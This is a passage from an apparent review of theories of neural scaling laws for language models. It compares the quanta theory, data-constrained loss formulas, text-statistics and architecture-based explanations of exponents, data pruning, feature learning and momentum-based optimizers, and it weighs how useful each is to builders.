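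Suppose that a skill useful for one token in a million appeared after 10 billion tokens of training, which contain 10,000 examples of its use. If a skill useful for one token in 100 million needs the same number of examples, it should appear after a trillion tokens. If α is 1/3, the rarer skill is also about 32 times further down the list, so it should need a model about 32 times larger. These forecasts depend on the assumed link between frequency and learning time. With the relationship that the team measured in the parity tasks, the rarer skill would appear after about 420 billion tokens, and a strong Domino effect could make it appear much earlier still.

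Obtaining the list is harder. The gradient method used only tokens that the model already predicted with a probability of at least 90%, so it can describe the skills a model has but not the next one it will acquire. A builder could apply the method to a larger model, but only after someone has trained it. Counting words in the training data would not produce the list either, because a skill such as arithmetic can help predict tokens that have nothing visible in common. Ranking skills by frequency may also give the wrong order, since a common skill may depend on a rare one. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent but acknowledge that a hierarchy might be more realistic.

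The abilities that users care about, such as writing a working program, presumably combine many quanta. According to the theory, a test score improves gradually if the relevant quanta are spread widely along the list, and jumps if they are close together or if only one matters. This would explain why some scores rise steadily with scale while others jump, but so far the theory has explained this only in hindsight. Other researchers attribute many of the jumps to how tests are scored. Hu and colleagues' learned predictor already forecasts task scores without any list of skills, but only once a run is under way, so the quanta theory would be most useful before a run begins.

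A list would also help a builder choose data. In ordinary text the common quanta appear far more often than τ times, and under the theory the extra examples are wasted. A builder who could supply exactly τ examples of each quantum would teach the model D/τ quanta instead of (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The data exponent would then rise from α/(1+α) to α, or from 1/4 to 1/3 when α is 1/3. But the builder would have to know which skill each piece of text teaches, and would need a much larger pool of text to find enough examples of the rare skills. *Skill-it!* (Chen et al., 2023), which Michaud and colleagues cite, arranges skills in a hierarchy and selects data that teach the desired ones more efficiently. Its goal is more modest, because the builder chooses the skills in advance.

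### A scaling law for scarce text

The quanta theory has been more useful to builders who have plenty of compute but are running out of text. They have to train on the same text repeatedly, so they need to know how loss depends on the number of unique tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a formula for the lowest loss that a model with N parameters can reach on U unique tokens under the best training settings.

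The Chinchilla formula is a poor candidate because it adds separate terms for model size and data. It implies that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in every model, however small. But a very small model has no room for what the extra text could teach it. The quanta picture allows for this. Xu and colleagues take the following law from a 2026 essay by Michaud:

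L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

The bracket is the reciprocal of the number of quanta the model has learned. When N is small, the first term dominates and extra text makes little difference. Xu and colleagues added a constant, ρ, for how sharply a model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text, and called the result SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1 gives back the Quanta law. When ρ is very large, the scarcer resource alone determines the loss.

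They tested the laws on models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate, number of passes over the text and weight decay (which discourages memorization by repeatedly shrinking the weights). The benefit of more text did grow with model size. They compared the two quanta-based laws with the Chinchilla formula and with Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 empirical law for repeated data. In one test, they fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the five runs with 400 million. In another, they fitted the laws to separate experiments by Kim and colleagues.

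| Law | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 runs | Typical error, predicted 400-million-token runs | Typical error, Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Both laws based on quanta beat both empirical laws in every test, and the Quanta law used the fewest constants. On the predicted runs, the Quanta law's error was half of Chinchilla's, and SoftQ's was a fifth of Chinchilla's.

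It is less clear how much of this success is due to the theory. Maloney, Roberts and Sully's random-feature model, which doesn't involve skills, also puts model size and data inside one bracket. So does an empirical formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. SoftQ with ρ = 1 + α is Kaplan's formula plus an irreducible loss, with the data exponent fixed at α/(1+α). None of the four laws in the comparison had both a single bracket and two independent exponents, so the results can't show whether the link between the exponents improved the predictions or whether any formula that lets size and data interact would have done as well. Much of SoftQ's lead comes from the constant ρ, which has to be fitted.

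The prediction also covered a short distance, from 300 to 400 million tokens. For an infinitely large model, the fitted SoftQ law becomes

L = 0.306 + 2.249·U^(-0.125)

with U in billions of tokens. At 15 trillion tokens this gives a loss of about 1.0, well below the irreducible loss of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a different collection of text. A builder could reasonably use the law to plan a run somewhat larger than the pilots, but not one thousands of times larger.

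Within its range, the law can be used to decide when to stop enlarging a model. Once the size term in the bracket is small compared with the text term, extra parameters barely lower the loss, and the builder should look for more unique text or a better training method. Xu and colleagues recommend much stronger weight decay than usual. With 100 million unique tokens, the best values ranged from 0.4 to 3.2, compared with a standard 0.1. In a 257-million-parameter model, tuning weight decay and the other settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

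They also recommend training the model to predict the next token in a second copy of each passage, with some tokens hidden at random. This takes more compute per step, but it lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.006 in the smallest and about 0.03 in the two largest. Judging the benefit required an accurate law, because a gain of 0.03 is no larger than Chinchilla's error on the predicted runs. Using SoftQ, the team estimated that hiding tokens was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also improved on six of eight measures of task performance. Its biggest gain, ten percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it sounds, because the model trained without hidden tokens had scored 45%, worse than guessing.

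Both recommendations came from outside the quanta theory. Kim and colleagues had found by experiment that strong weight decay helps, and the idea of hiding tokens came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in missing words.

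## Are the exponents set by the text or by the architecture?

In the manifold, kernel and quanta theories, the exponents depend on a property of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues make this link most directly, by calculating the exponent for data from statistics of the text. Liu and Gore instead attribute the exponents to the way transformers work. A builder who accepts that the data sets the exponents should look for better text, while one who accepts Liu and Gore's account should stop trying to improve the exponents of ordinary transformers and work on the coefficients.

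### Reading the exponent off the text

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and it has to learn from training data which of those matter. Distant tokens have less influence on the next token than near ones, so a model needs more data to tell their influence from chance.

Take pairs of tokens that stand n places apart. Their correlation measures how much more often a given pair occurs at that distance than it would if the two tokens were independent. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the strength of these correlations falls roughly as n^(-β). (This β describes the text and has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula.) An estimate from D training tokens has a random error proportional to 1/√D, as in an opinion poll. The model can detect correlations out to the distance n* at which signal and error are about equal:

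n*^(-β) ∝ D^(-1/2), so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The next token also becomes less uncertain as the model sees more context. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty is above its final value by an amount proportional to n^(-γ). If the model makes good use of everything within its reach and of nothing beyond it, its reducible loss is

L − E ∝ n*^(-γ) ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If it learned more slowly, the speed of that learning would set the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in kernel methods and shallow networks, but not in transformers.

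They measured γ and β for TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Then they trained transformers on samples of different sizes and compared the exponents. The table gives the measured values as 95% intervals from the first eight points of each learning curve.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, decay of uncertainty with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
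| β, decay of correlation with distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the reducible loss, as predicted | 42 times | 136 times |

On TinyStories, doubling the model's reach takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

The team also ran a more demanding test, on the loss at each context length separately. In the theory, a model needs data in proportion to n^(2β) before it can use n tokens of context, and its loss then settles at a level proportional to n^(-γ). Going from 4 tokens of context to 16 should therefore stretch the learning curve 11-fold along the data axis and lower it by 36%. After the team rescaled the curves this way, they coincided for both collections, and the match became visibly worse when β was outside its error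 range. The one exception was the set of models patterned on Meta's Llama and trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the overall loss of these models still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain this discrepancy.

No earlier theory had predicted the data exponent for real text this well, but the prediction isn't fully independent of training. Counting pairs of tokens gives β, but counting can't give γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. To estimate γ, the team trained models and used their loss at each context length as an upper bound on the true uncertainty. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But a builder who wants to use the formula must first train a good model on a large sample.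 For WikiText, the estimate of γ uses only three points and the estimate of β uses six.

The test also covered only short distances, since even with the largest samples the models' reach was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. With a β of 0.94, a dataset 10,000 times larger would extend a reach of 30 tokens to about 4,000. But correlations in WikiText begin to decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent should change there. A builder would value this forecast, because a curve fitted to smaller runs can't predict the change. Testing it would take more text than WikiText provides.

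### From word frequencies to scaling

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law, which is much easier to measure, and derives the scaling law in steps. If the exponent z in Zipf's law is above 1, the number of distinct words in a text of t tokens grows as t^b, where b = 1/z (Heaps' law). From this Dębowski derives Hilberg's hypothesis, that the total information in a text contains a part that grows as t^b, more slowly than the text itself. The scaling law for data follows from Hilberg's hypothesis.

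A toy example shows why. It has the same structure as Hutter's model, in which a learner knows a feature after seeing it once. Imagine a text made of statements about facts, each of them true or false by the toss of a coin, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. After t statements the reader has met about t^b different facts, so new ones appear at a rate proportional to t^(b-1), and the excess loss falls as

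L − E ∝ t^(-(1-b))

Measurements with a text-compression program put b near 0.8, which gives an exponent of 0.2 for data. In the quanta theory, which has the same structure, the exponent for model size is then (1 − b)/b, or 0.25. Dębowski notes that both are far above Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. They are also well below the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.37 and 0.35. He concludes that derivations of this kind probably can't account for the wide variety of reported exponents.

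The two theories based on text also disagree with each other. If part of the information in a text grows as t^b, the corresponding uncertainty falls with context as n^(-(1-b)), so 1 − b is the same quantity as γ. The data exponent is then γ in Dębowski's chain, while Cagnetta and colleagues divide γ by 2β. For TinyStories, Dębowski's chain gives 0.325 and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives 0.185, which fits the measured curves better. In the compression measurements, b barely differs between languages, including those with very different scripts, so builders could have little room to change the exponent even if text sets it.

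### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They built a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from node to node, choosing each neighbour with equal probability. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node. The average node has about 13 neighbours, and no node is much more common than the rest, so nothing in these data follows a power law.

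The loss followed a power law anyway, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fits was about 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential curves for model size and 24 times smaller for data. Some of this is to be expected, because a program that only counted how often each node follows each other node would have a data exponent of 1, as in variance-limited scaling. The exponent for model size has no such simple explanation, and the team suggests studying how larger networks make it easier for training to find good solutions. Power laws might also develop inside the trained network even when the data contain none.

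The random-walk results show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't, but not that the exponent is the same for every dataset. On a smaller graph, with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, both exponents were about 0.67. The team then trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on increasingly complex sequences, from text in which each token depends only on the one before it to ordinary web text.

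| Training text | Estimated entropy per token | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Changing the text while holding the architecture constant roughly halved the exponent for model size. Most of that change came in the step from pairs of tokens to the simplest transformer-generated text. The differences between the last three rows are no larger than the spread within each experiment. These results therefore contradict the idea that data never matter, but they are compatible with all reasonably complex text giving similar exponents. The choice of parameterization also changed the exponent for web text. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents shift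 with the range of runs included in a fit, and that the random-graph results needed a careful search for good training settings.

### Softmax and the slow approach to certainty

Liu and Gore try to explain why exponents should be the same for different texts. They start from one mechanism for training time, one for width and one for depth.

The mechanism for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of the token's score, so a model can make one token almost certain only by scoring it much higher than the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training widens this gap more and more slowly.

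Let s be the typical spread of the scores, and suppose that the right prediction is nearly always close to certain, so that the ideal s is very large. At a finite s, the model is still unsure in contexts where the two best scores are nearly tied. The share of such contexts is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The gradient, which drives training, is the slope of this curve and is proportional to 1/s². If t is training time, counted in steps weighted by the learning rate, then

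ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ t and L − E ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(-1/3)

Halving the loss takes eight times as long, because s has twice as far to grow and grows at a quarter of the speed. When a model sees each token once, with a constant batch size and learning rate, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for data is also 1/3.

The team tested this on a one-layer network that learned to imitate a teacher network with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell almost exponentially when the teacher's probabilities were fairly even, but as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. In numerical checks, the loss was proportional to s^(-1.15) and the gradient to s^(-2.26), which together imply a time exponent of 0.35. The result didn't depend on the details of the teacher, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by "universal". Physicists use the word for exponents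 that many different systems share.

In this model, the power law applies only once s exceeds about √(2 ln n), where n is the number of possible tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that threshold is about 4.7. The power law ends as s approaches its ideal value, and the loss then falls faster. The team also examined the Pythia language models at several stages of training and concluded that the models' predictions were peaked enough for the mechanism to apply.

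### Width and depth

For width, the explanation is superposition. A transformer of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, but it has to represent far more than m features, so it gives them slightly overlapping directions and they interfere with one another. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, and also halves the loss if interference causes most of the error.

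In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the strength of superposition in their toy model determined whether the exponent depended on the data. When superposition was weak, the model represented only the most common features, and the exponent depended on the frequencies of those it left out, much as in the quanta theory. When superposition was strong, the model represented every feature imperfectly, and the loss was proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed.

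The exponent for depth is the least settled. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that most layers make small, similar changes to the model's internal state, rather than each building on the last to reach a higher level of abstraction. They propose that the layers produce separate estimates of the same quantity, which are then averaged. If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ. The data fit this better than the alternative they considered, in which layers are successive steps along a smooth path and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. They say they can't rule out other mechanisms with the same result.

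A later experiment, reported in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests why layers might average. It compared ordinary attention, which uses softmax to concentrate on a few tokens, with a linear version that can't concentrate this way. The models saw a series of labeled examples and had to label a new one.

| Task | Linear attention | Ordinary attention |
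|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the matching example | Loss falls with depth as a power law that depends on the data's spectrum | One layer is enough |
| Average the labels of the two closest examples | Loss stops falling after one or two layers | Reducible loss falls roughly as 1/ℓ for every spectrum tested |

Linear attention learned the strong patterns in the data first and needed more layers for the weak ones, as in the kernel models. Ordinary attention learned both at the same time. If this carries over to language models, the exponents in kernel theories depend on the data because those theories leave out the nonlinear parts of a transformer.

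However, the averaging was partly built into the setup. Peng and colleagues kept the representation of the examples fixed from layer to layer, so the network's output was exactly an average of separate predictions. They saw similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling when they relaxed this constraint. They also found that adding layers doesn't average out errors that all layers share. Some of the fitted irreducible loss may therefore come from the architecture, not from the unpredictability of text.

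### From three mechanisms to one formula

Liu and Gore add the contributions together:

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

The exponents are fixed, and everything specific to a text or a design goes into the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ. A transformer has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so a 1% increase in width adds about 2% to its size and a 1% increase in depth adds 1%. At the best shape, the last parameter spent on width must lower the loss as much as the last one spent on depth. This happens when the width term is twice the depth term:

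c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, so m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

Since this ratio stays constant, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and the two terms combine into a single model-size term, c_N/N^(1/3).

For a fixed compute budget C, the best split again makes the model-size and data terms equal, with D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3. The reducible loss is then

L − E = 2·√(c_N·c_D)·(6/C)^(1/6)

At this optimum, the data term makes up half of the reducible loss, width a third and depth a sixth.

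### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fitted these formulas to three sets of models: eight from the Pythia family, the recovered Chinchilla runs, and 404 runs from Farseer, a scaling study published in 2025. They also repeated the fits with the exponents left free, to check whether the best-fitting values would be the same.

| Models | Exponents when left free | Best ratio of width to depth | Best tokens per parameter |
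|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 | 37 ± 7 | 60 ± 38 |
| Chinchilla | Data: 0.34 ± 0.01; width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 | 64 ± 6 | 36 ± 2 |
| Farseer | Data: 0.349 ± 0.009; model size: 0.30 ± 0.01 | Not measurable | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

The exponents for time and data are close to 1/3 in all three sets, which is the best evidence for the theory. In the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, the lowest loss at each compute level also fits an exponent of 1/6 well.

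The evidence on model size is weaker. Farseer's free exponent of 0.30 is more than three standard errors below 1/3, so a thousandfold increase in parameters would reduce the model-size term 8-fold instead of 10-fold. Chinchilla's exponent for width is about two standard errors below 1, and the depth exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4. All the Farseer models have the same ratio of width to depth, so they can't be used to separate the effects of the two. The Pythia fit has three estimated constants but is based on only six models.

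They also left out runs that they judged too short or too poorly trained for the formula to apply, including 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs. They dropped the number of runs that made the fitted constants most precise with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values. This is reasonable for a law that should hold only for large, well-trained models, but it tends to remove the runs that disagree with the theory.

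The coefficients are also less certain than the error bars suggest. When Liu and Gore fitted the same 235 Chinchilla runs with a single term for model size instead of separate terms for width and depth, c_N rose from 327 to 374. Because the formula depends on the cube of c_N, this 14% increase lowers the number of tokens per parameter, the figure a builder would most like to know, from 36 to 24. Choosing between the two versions of the theory therefore changes that figure by 12, far more than the stated uncertainty of 2.

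The formula also seems to exaggerate the importance of shape in very shallow networks. Kaplan and colleagues found that a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model that was 1,600 wide and had a similar number of parameters. With exactly the same number of parameters, a 6-layer model would be about 4,500 wide. Using the Chinchilla coefficients, the formula predicts that this model's loss would be about 0.28 higher than the 48-layer model's, a difference of more than 10% of the total loss. This doesn't refute the formula, because the coefficients come from other models and other text, and the formula is meant for deep networks. But it shows that builders shouldn't use the formula far outside the range of shapes used to fit its constants.

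Gore co-authored all the papers on these mechanisms and the one that combines them. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs further testing, and independent groups have not yet confirmed most of it.

### What a builder should do under each view

If text sets the exponent, builders should want text in which context quickly reduces uncertainty (a large γ) and distant tokens remain strongly related (a small β). With a thousand times more data, the exponent predicted for TinyStories would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 3.6, compared with 2.7 for WikiText.

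This advice is hard to follow, because loss on one text isn't comparable with loss on another. Simple stories have a better exponent than Wikipedia, but they are poor training data for a model that needs to answer factual questions. The theory could help in choosing between sources of similar content, and β at least can be measured just by counting, but current estimates aren't precise enough. Even for collections as different as TinyStories and WikiText, the predicted exponents are only about one and a half combined standard errors apart.

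If transformers set the exponents, a builder who uses them can improve only the coefficients. Under Liu and Gore's formulas, a 10% cut in c_D has the same effect as using 1.37 times the compute, at every scale. The same cut in c_m is equivalent to 1.23 times the compute, and in c_ℓ to 1.11 times. Liu and Gore expect c_m to depend on how often different features occur in the data, and c_ℓ on design choices such as the activation function and normalization. But the theory doesn't yet predict any of these coefficients from the design, so a builder still has to change something, train several models and fit the curve again.

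One coefficient does have a formula: the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. This is because training time depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, so a larger batch uses more tokens for the same progress. If a builder doubles the batch size and raises the learning rate by a factor of √2, as is common, the best ratio rises by about 40%. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's high ratio may partly reflect its large batches of two million tokens. The estimate of Pythia's ratio, 60 with an uncertainty of 38, is too imprecise to confirm this, but a builder could test the formula on small models with little compute. If the formula is right, the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds only for particular training settings.

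The theory's prediction about model shape is easier to check. For the Chinchilla models, it predicts an optimal width of about 64 times the depth, and the Chinchilla, Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer models all cluster around that ratio. Liu and Gore report that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, although their coefficients give closer to 7% at the ends of that range. The theory explains why shape matters so little, but it wouldn't have changed anyone's design, because builders had already found shapes close to the predicted optimum.

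Fixed exponents could be more useful for forecasting. A builder who trusts them has to estimate only three constants from pilot runs instead of five, and doesn't have to worry that a small error in a fitted exponent will cause a forecast error that grows with scale. But if the true exponent for model size were 0.30, trusting the fixed value would lead to bad forecasts.

The two views also differ on whether repeating text helps once new text runs out. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a second pass over the same text adds no evidence about distant correlations, so it doesn't lengthen the context the model can use. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps limits training, not the amount of text. They think that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further steps on the same text may keep lowering the loss. Xu and colleagues' experiments count against a strong version of this claim,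 because the lowest loss they could reach still depended on the number of unique tokens, however many passes they allowed. But they used at most 400 million unique tokens, which may be too few for Liu and Gore's argument to apply.

### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory could be right about a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly even, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the text. Later the predictions become peaked, and the exponent becomes 1/3. Small academic experiments would then give exponents like 0.14 to 0.19, while large training runs would give exponents near the 0.28 to 0.37 of the Chinchilla fits.

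The evidence so far doesn't clearly support this. If the exponent rose during training, fits that included larger datasets should give higher values. On TinyStories, the middle of the measured range instead fell from 0.186 with the first five points to 0.162 with the first twelve. But Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a decline when the model's reach approaches the longest context it can process, so the drop doesn't settle the question either.

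A simpler explanation is that the two sides measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained both γ and the measured exponents by fitting straight lines to the total loss on log-log axes, without subtracting an irreducible loss E. Irreducible loss would lower both numbers in about the same proportion, so their prediction would still match their measurement, but neither number would be comparable with an exponent from a fit that includes E. An exponent of 1/3 for the reducible loss would appear as 0.185 on TinyStories if about 45% of the total loss were irreducible, and as 0.141 on WikiText if about 58% were. Nobody has established that the irreducible shares are this high, but they are not implausible.

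To separate these possibilities, a team could train the same architecture on several texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β), continue until the spread of the scores was well above the threshold of about 4.7, and estimate the irreducible loss for each text in the same way. If the architecture sets the exponent, the slopes should approach 1/3 for every text as the spread grows. If the text sets it, the slopes should continue to differ, in the order predicted by γ/(2β). The difference would be clear, since a tenfold increase in data would leave 46% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 1/3 and 65% with one of 0.185. The main difficulty would be estimating the irreducible loss, because an error there could make either theory look right.

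## Has theory shown how to make loss fall faster with scale?

Whatever determines the scaling exponents, a theory would help builders most by showing how to raise one, because the compute saved would then grow with scale. Of the several proposals theorists have made, the boldest concerned the choice of training data, and the one that has come closest to practical use concerns the optimizer.

### Keeping only the hard examples

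Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that error could fall exponentially with the number of training examples instead of as a power law. Going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much data under a typical power law, but an exponential curve could require only a few more well-chosen examples.

They worked out the argument for a perceptron, a one-layer classifier, that learns to imitate another perceptron. The second perceptron sorts inputs into two classes on either side of a flat boundary. Most random examples lie far from the boundary and add little to what the learner has already learned, so the error falls only as 1/D. Suppose a builder first trains a rough model, uses it to estimate how far each example is from the boundary, and keeps only the nearest ones, which are the hardest. If the builder always keeps the same share, the error falls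 exponentially at first but then goes back to falling as 1/D. For the exponential drop to continue, the builder has to keep a smaller share as the pool of data grows.

The exponential curve therefore applies only to the number of examples the builder keeps. The pool of collected examples has to grow faster than the training set, so the method saves training compute but not data collection. The theory also predicts that builders with little data should keep the easy examples, because a model that hasn't learned the basics will overfit the hard ones.

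Sorscher and colleagues confirmed the switch from easy to hard examples with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that error fell faster than a power law as the number of examples kept grew, on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, a much larger collection. But the method needs a good way to rank examples. They compared ten on ImageNet, where most did poorly and the best took a lot of compute and needed a label for every image. They then developed a ranking that worked about as well with less compute and no labels.

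*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes that such rankings can beat a power law. It argues that pruning by score generally fails when a builder keeps 30% of the data or less, and the exponential curve depends on keeping smaller and smaller shares of the data.

Experiments on language models are evidence against heavy pruning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best amount of filtering changes predictably with scale, and that larger models do better with less of it, even before any text has to be repeated. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the best filter for a model with enough parameters and compute can be no filter at all. These filters mostly select text for quality or relevance, not difficulty, so the results don't test the perceptron theory directly, but they give builders a reason not to prune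 more heavily at each new scale.

Better text can still lower the coefficient. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla formula and tested it by adding controlled amounts of noise to training data. In their formula, a fixed improvement in quality multiplies the effective amount of data by a constant, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

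### When learned features raise the exponent

Kernel models with fixed features predicted scaling exponents too small for image classifiers that learn their own features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated how much of the gap feature learning could explain. They let gradient descent also adjust the features in their earlier solvable model. The network in this model can strengthen the features it started with but can't create new ones.

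Let r be the exponent with which loss falls over training steps when the features are fixed. If r is at least 1, the task is easy and feature learning doesn't change the exponent. If r is below 1, the task is hard and the exponent becomes

2r/(1 + r)

This happens because learning speeds up as training goes on, so that t steps achieve what t^(2/(1+r)) steps would with fixed features.

| Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with learned features | Steps needed to halve the loss, fixed | Steps needed to halve the loss, learned |
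|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | about 1,000,000 times | about 1,400 times |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 16 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

On the hardest tasks, the exponent for training steps nearly doubles while the exponent for model size stays the same, so the best allocation shifts towards larger models and fewer steps. In the earlier experiment on telling animals from objects, the measured spectrum gave an r of 0.075 and a compute exponent of 0.05, which the new formula raises to 0.14 and 0.072. Bordelon and colleagues report that the new exponents describe such image classifiers more accurately, and that networks fitting artificial functions on a circle also behaved as predicted.

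They didn't test language models, but a rough calculation is possible. If the target depends equally on every pattern, the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 for model size implies a data exponent of 0.26 with fixed features and 0.41 with learned ones. The measured data exponent is 0.37, so the prediction with learned features is closer. However, the 0.35 comes from the same fit as the 0.37, and equal dependence on every pattern is a convenient assumption.

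For builders, the theory mostly explains an advantage they already had, since they were training networks that learn features long before anyone derived the formula. It also implies that, with some choices of initial weights and learning rates, a network could move back towards the poorer exponent as it gets wider, because its features change less and less. Maximal update parameterization, the rule that Barkeshli and colleagues tried, prevents this.

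### An optimizer with a growing memory

The clearest example of a solvable model leading to better language models involves momentum. An optimizer with momentum follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. In AdamW, this average typically covers about ten steps, regardless of how long the training run is.

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) studies momentum in the random-feature model that Paquette and colleagues had divided into phases. It proves that momentum with a fixed memory has the same exponents as plain gradient descent. When batches are small, the underlying gradient hardly changes over ten steps, so averaging gradients over those steps has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. The exponent can change only if the memory grows during training.

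But a long memory also accumulates noise from thousands of small batches, and training diverges. Damping the momentum solved this. The weight on the average then grows only as t^(1−κ) rather than in proportion to t, where t is the number of steps so far and κ is a constant the builder chooses. If pattern i in the data has strength i^(-b), with b above 1, the best κ is 1/b. For κ from 1/b up to 1, t steps achieve as much as t^(2−κ) steps of gradient descent. With b = 4/3, for example, the best κ is 3/4, which raises a time exponent of 0.25 to 0.31.

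The team also trained LSTM language models. The damped optimizer had a better compute exponent than plain gradient descent, and did best with a κ of about 0.7. This was encouraging, but builders train language models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent.

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues then compared an optimizer called ADANA with AdamW in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). ADANA resembles AdamW but uses gradients from roughly the last eighth of the steps so far, which is about 125 steps at step 1,000 and 12,500 at step 100,000. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. κ had a similar effect to the one in the solvable model.

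| Value of κ | Solvable model | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Training diverges | Worse than AdamW |
| Intermediate | Faster than gradient descent, best at 1/b | Better than AdamW, best near 0.85 |
| 1 | Same exponents as gradient descent | About the same as AdamW with matching weight decay |

At the largest sizes, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss. About a quarter of this gain came from a separate change, reducing weight decay in proportion to 1/t, which alone improved AdamW by about 10%. ADANA's advantage grew with model size when κ was 0.85 or above and shrank when κ was 0.8 or below.

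A higher exponent would produce a growing advantage, but ADANA's advantage grew less than the solvable model implies. With a κ of 0.85, t steps should be worth t^1.15. The smallest model trained for about 14,000 steps and the largest for about 800,000, so the advantage should have grown 1.8-fold. ADANA was already ahead of AdamW at the smallest size and finished ahead by a factor of about 1.4, so its advantage grew less than 1.4-fold.

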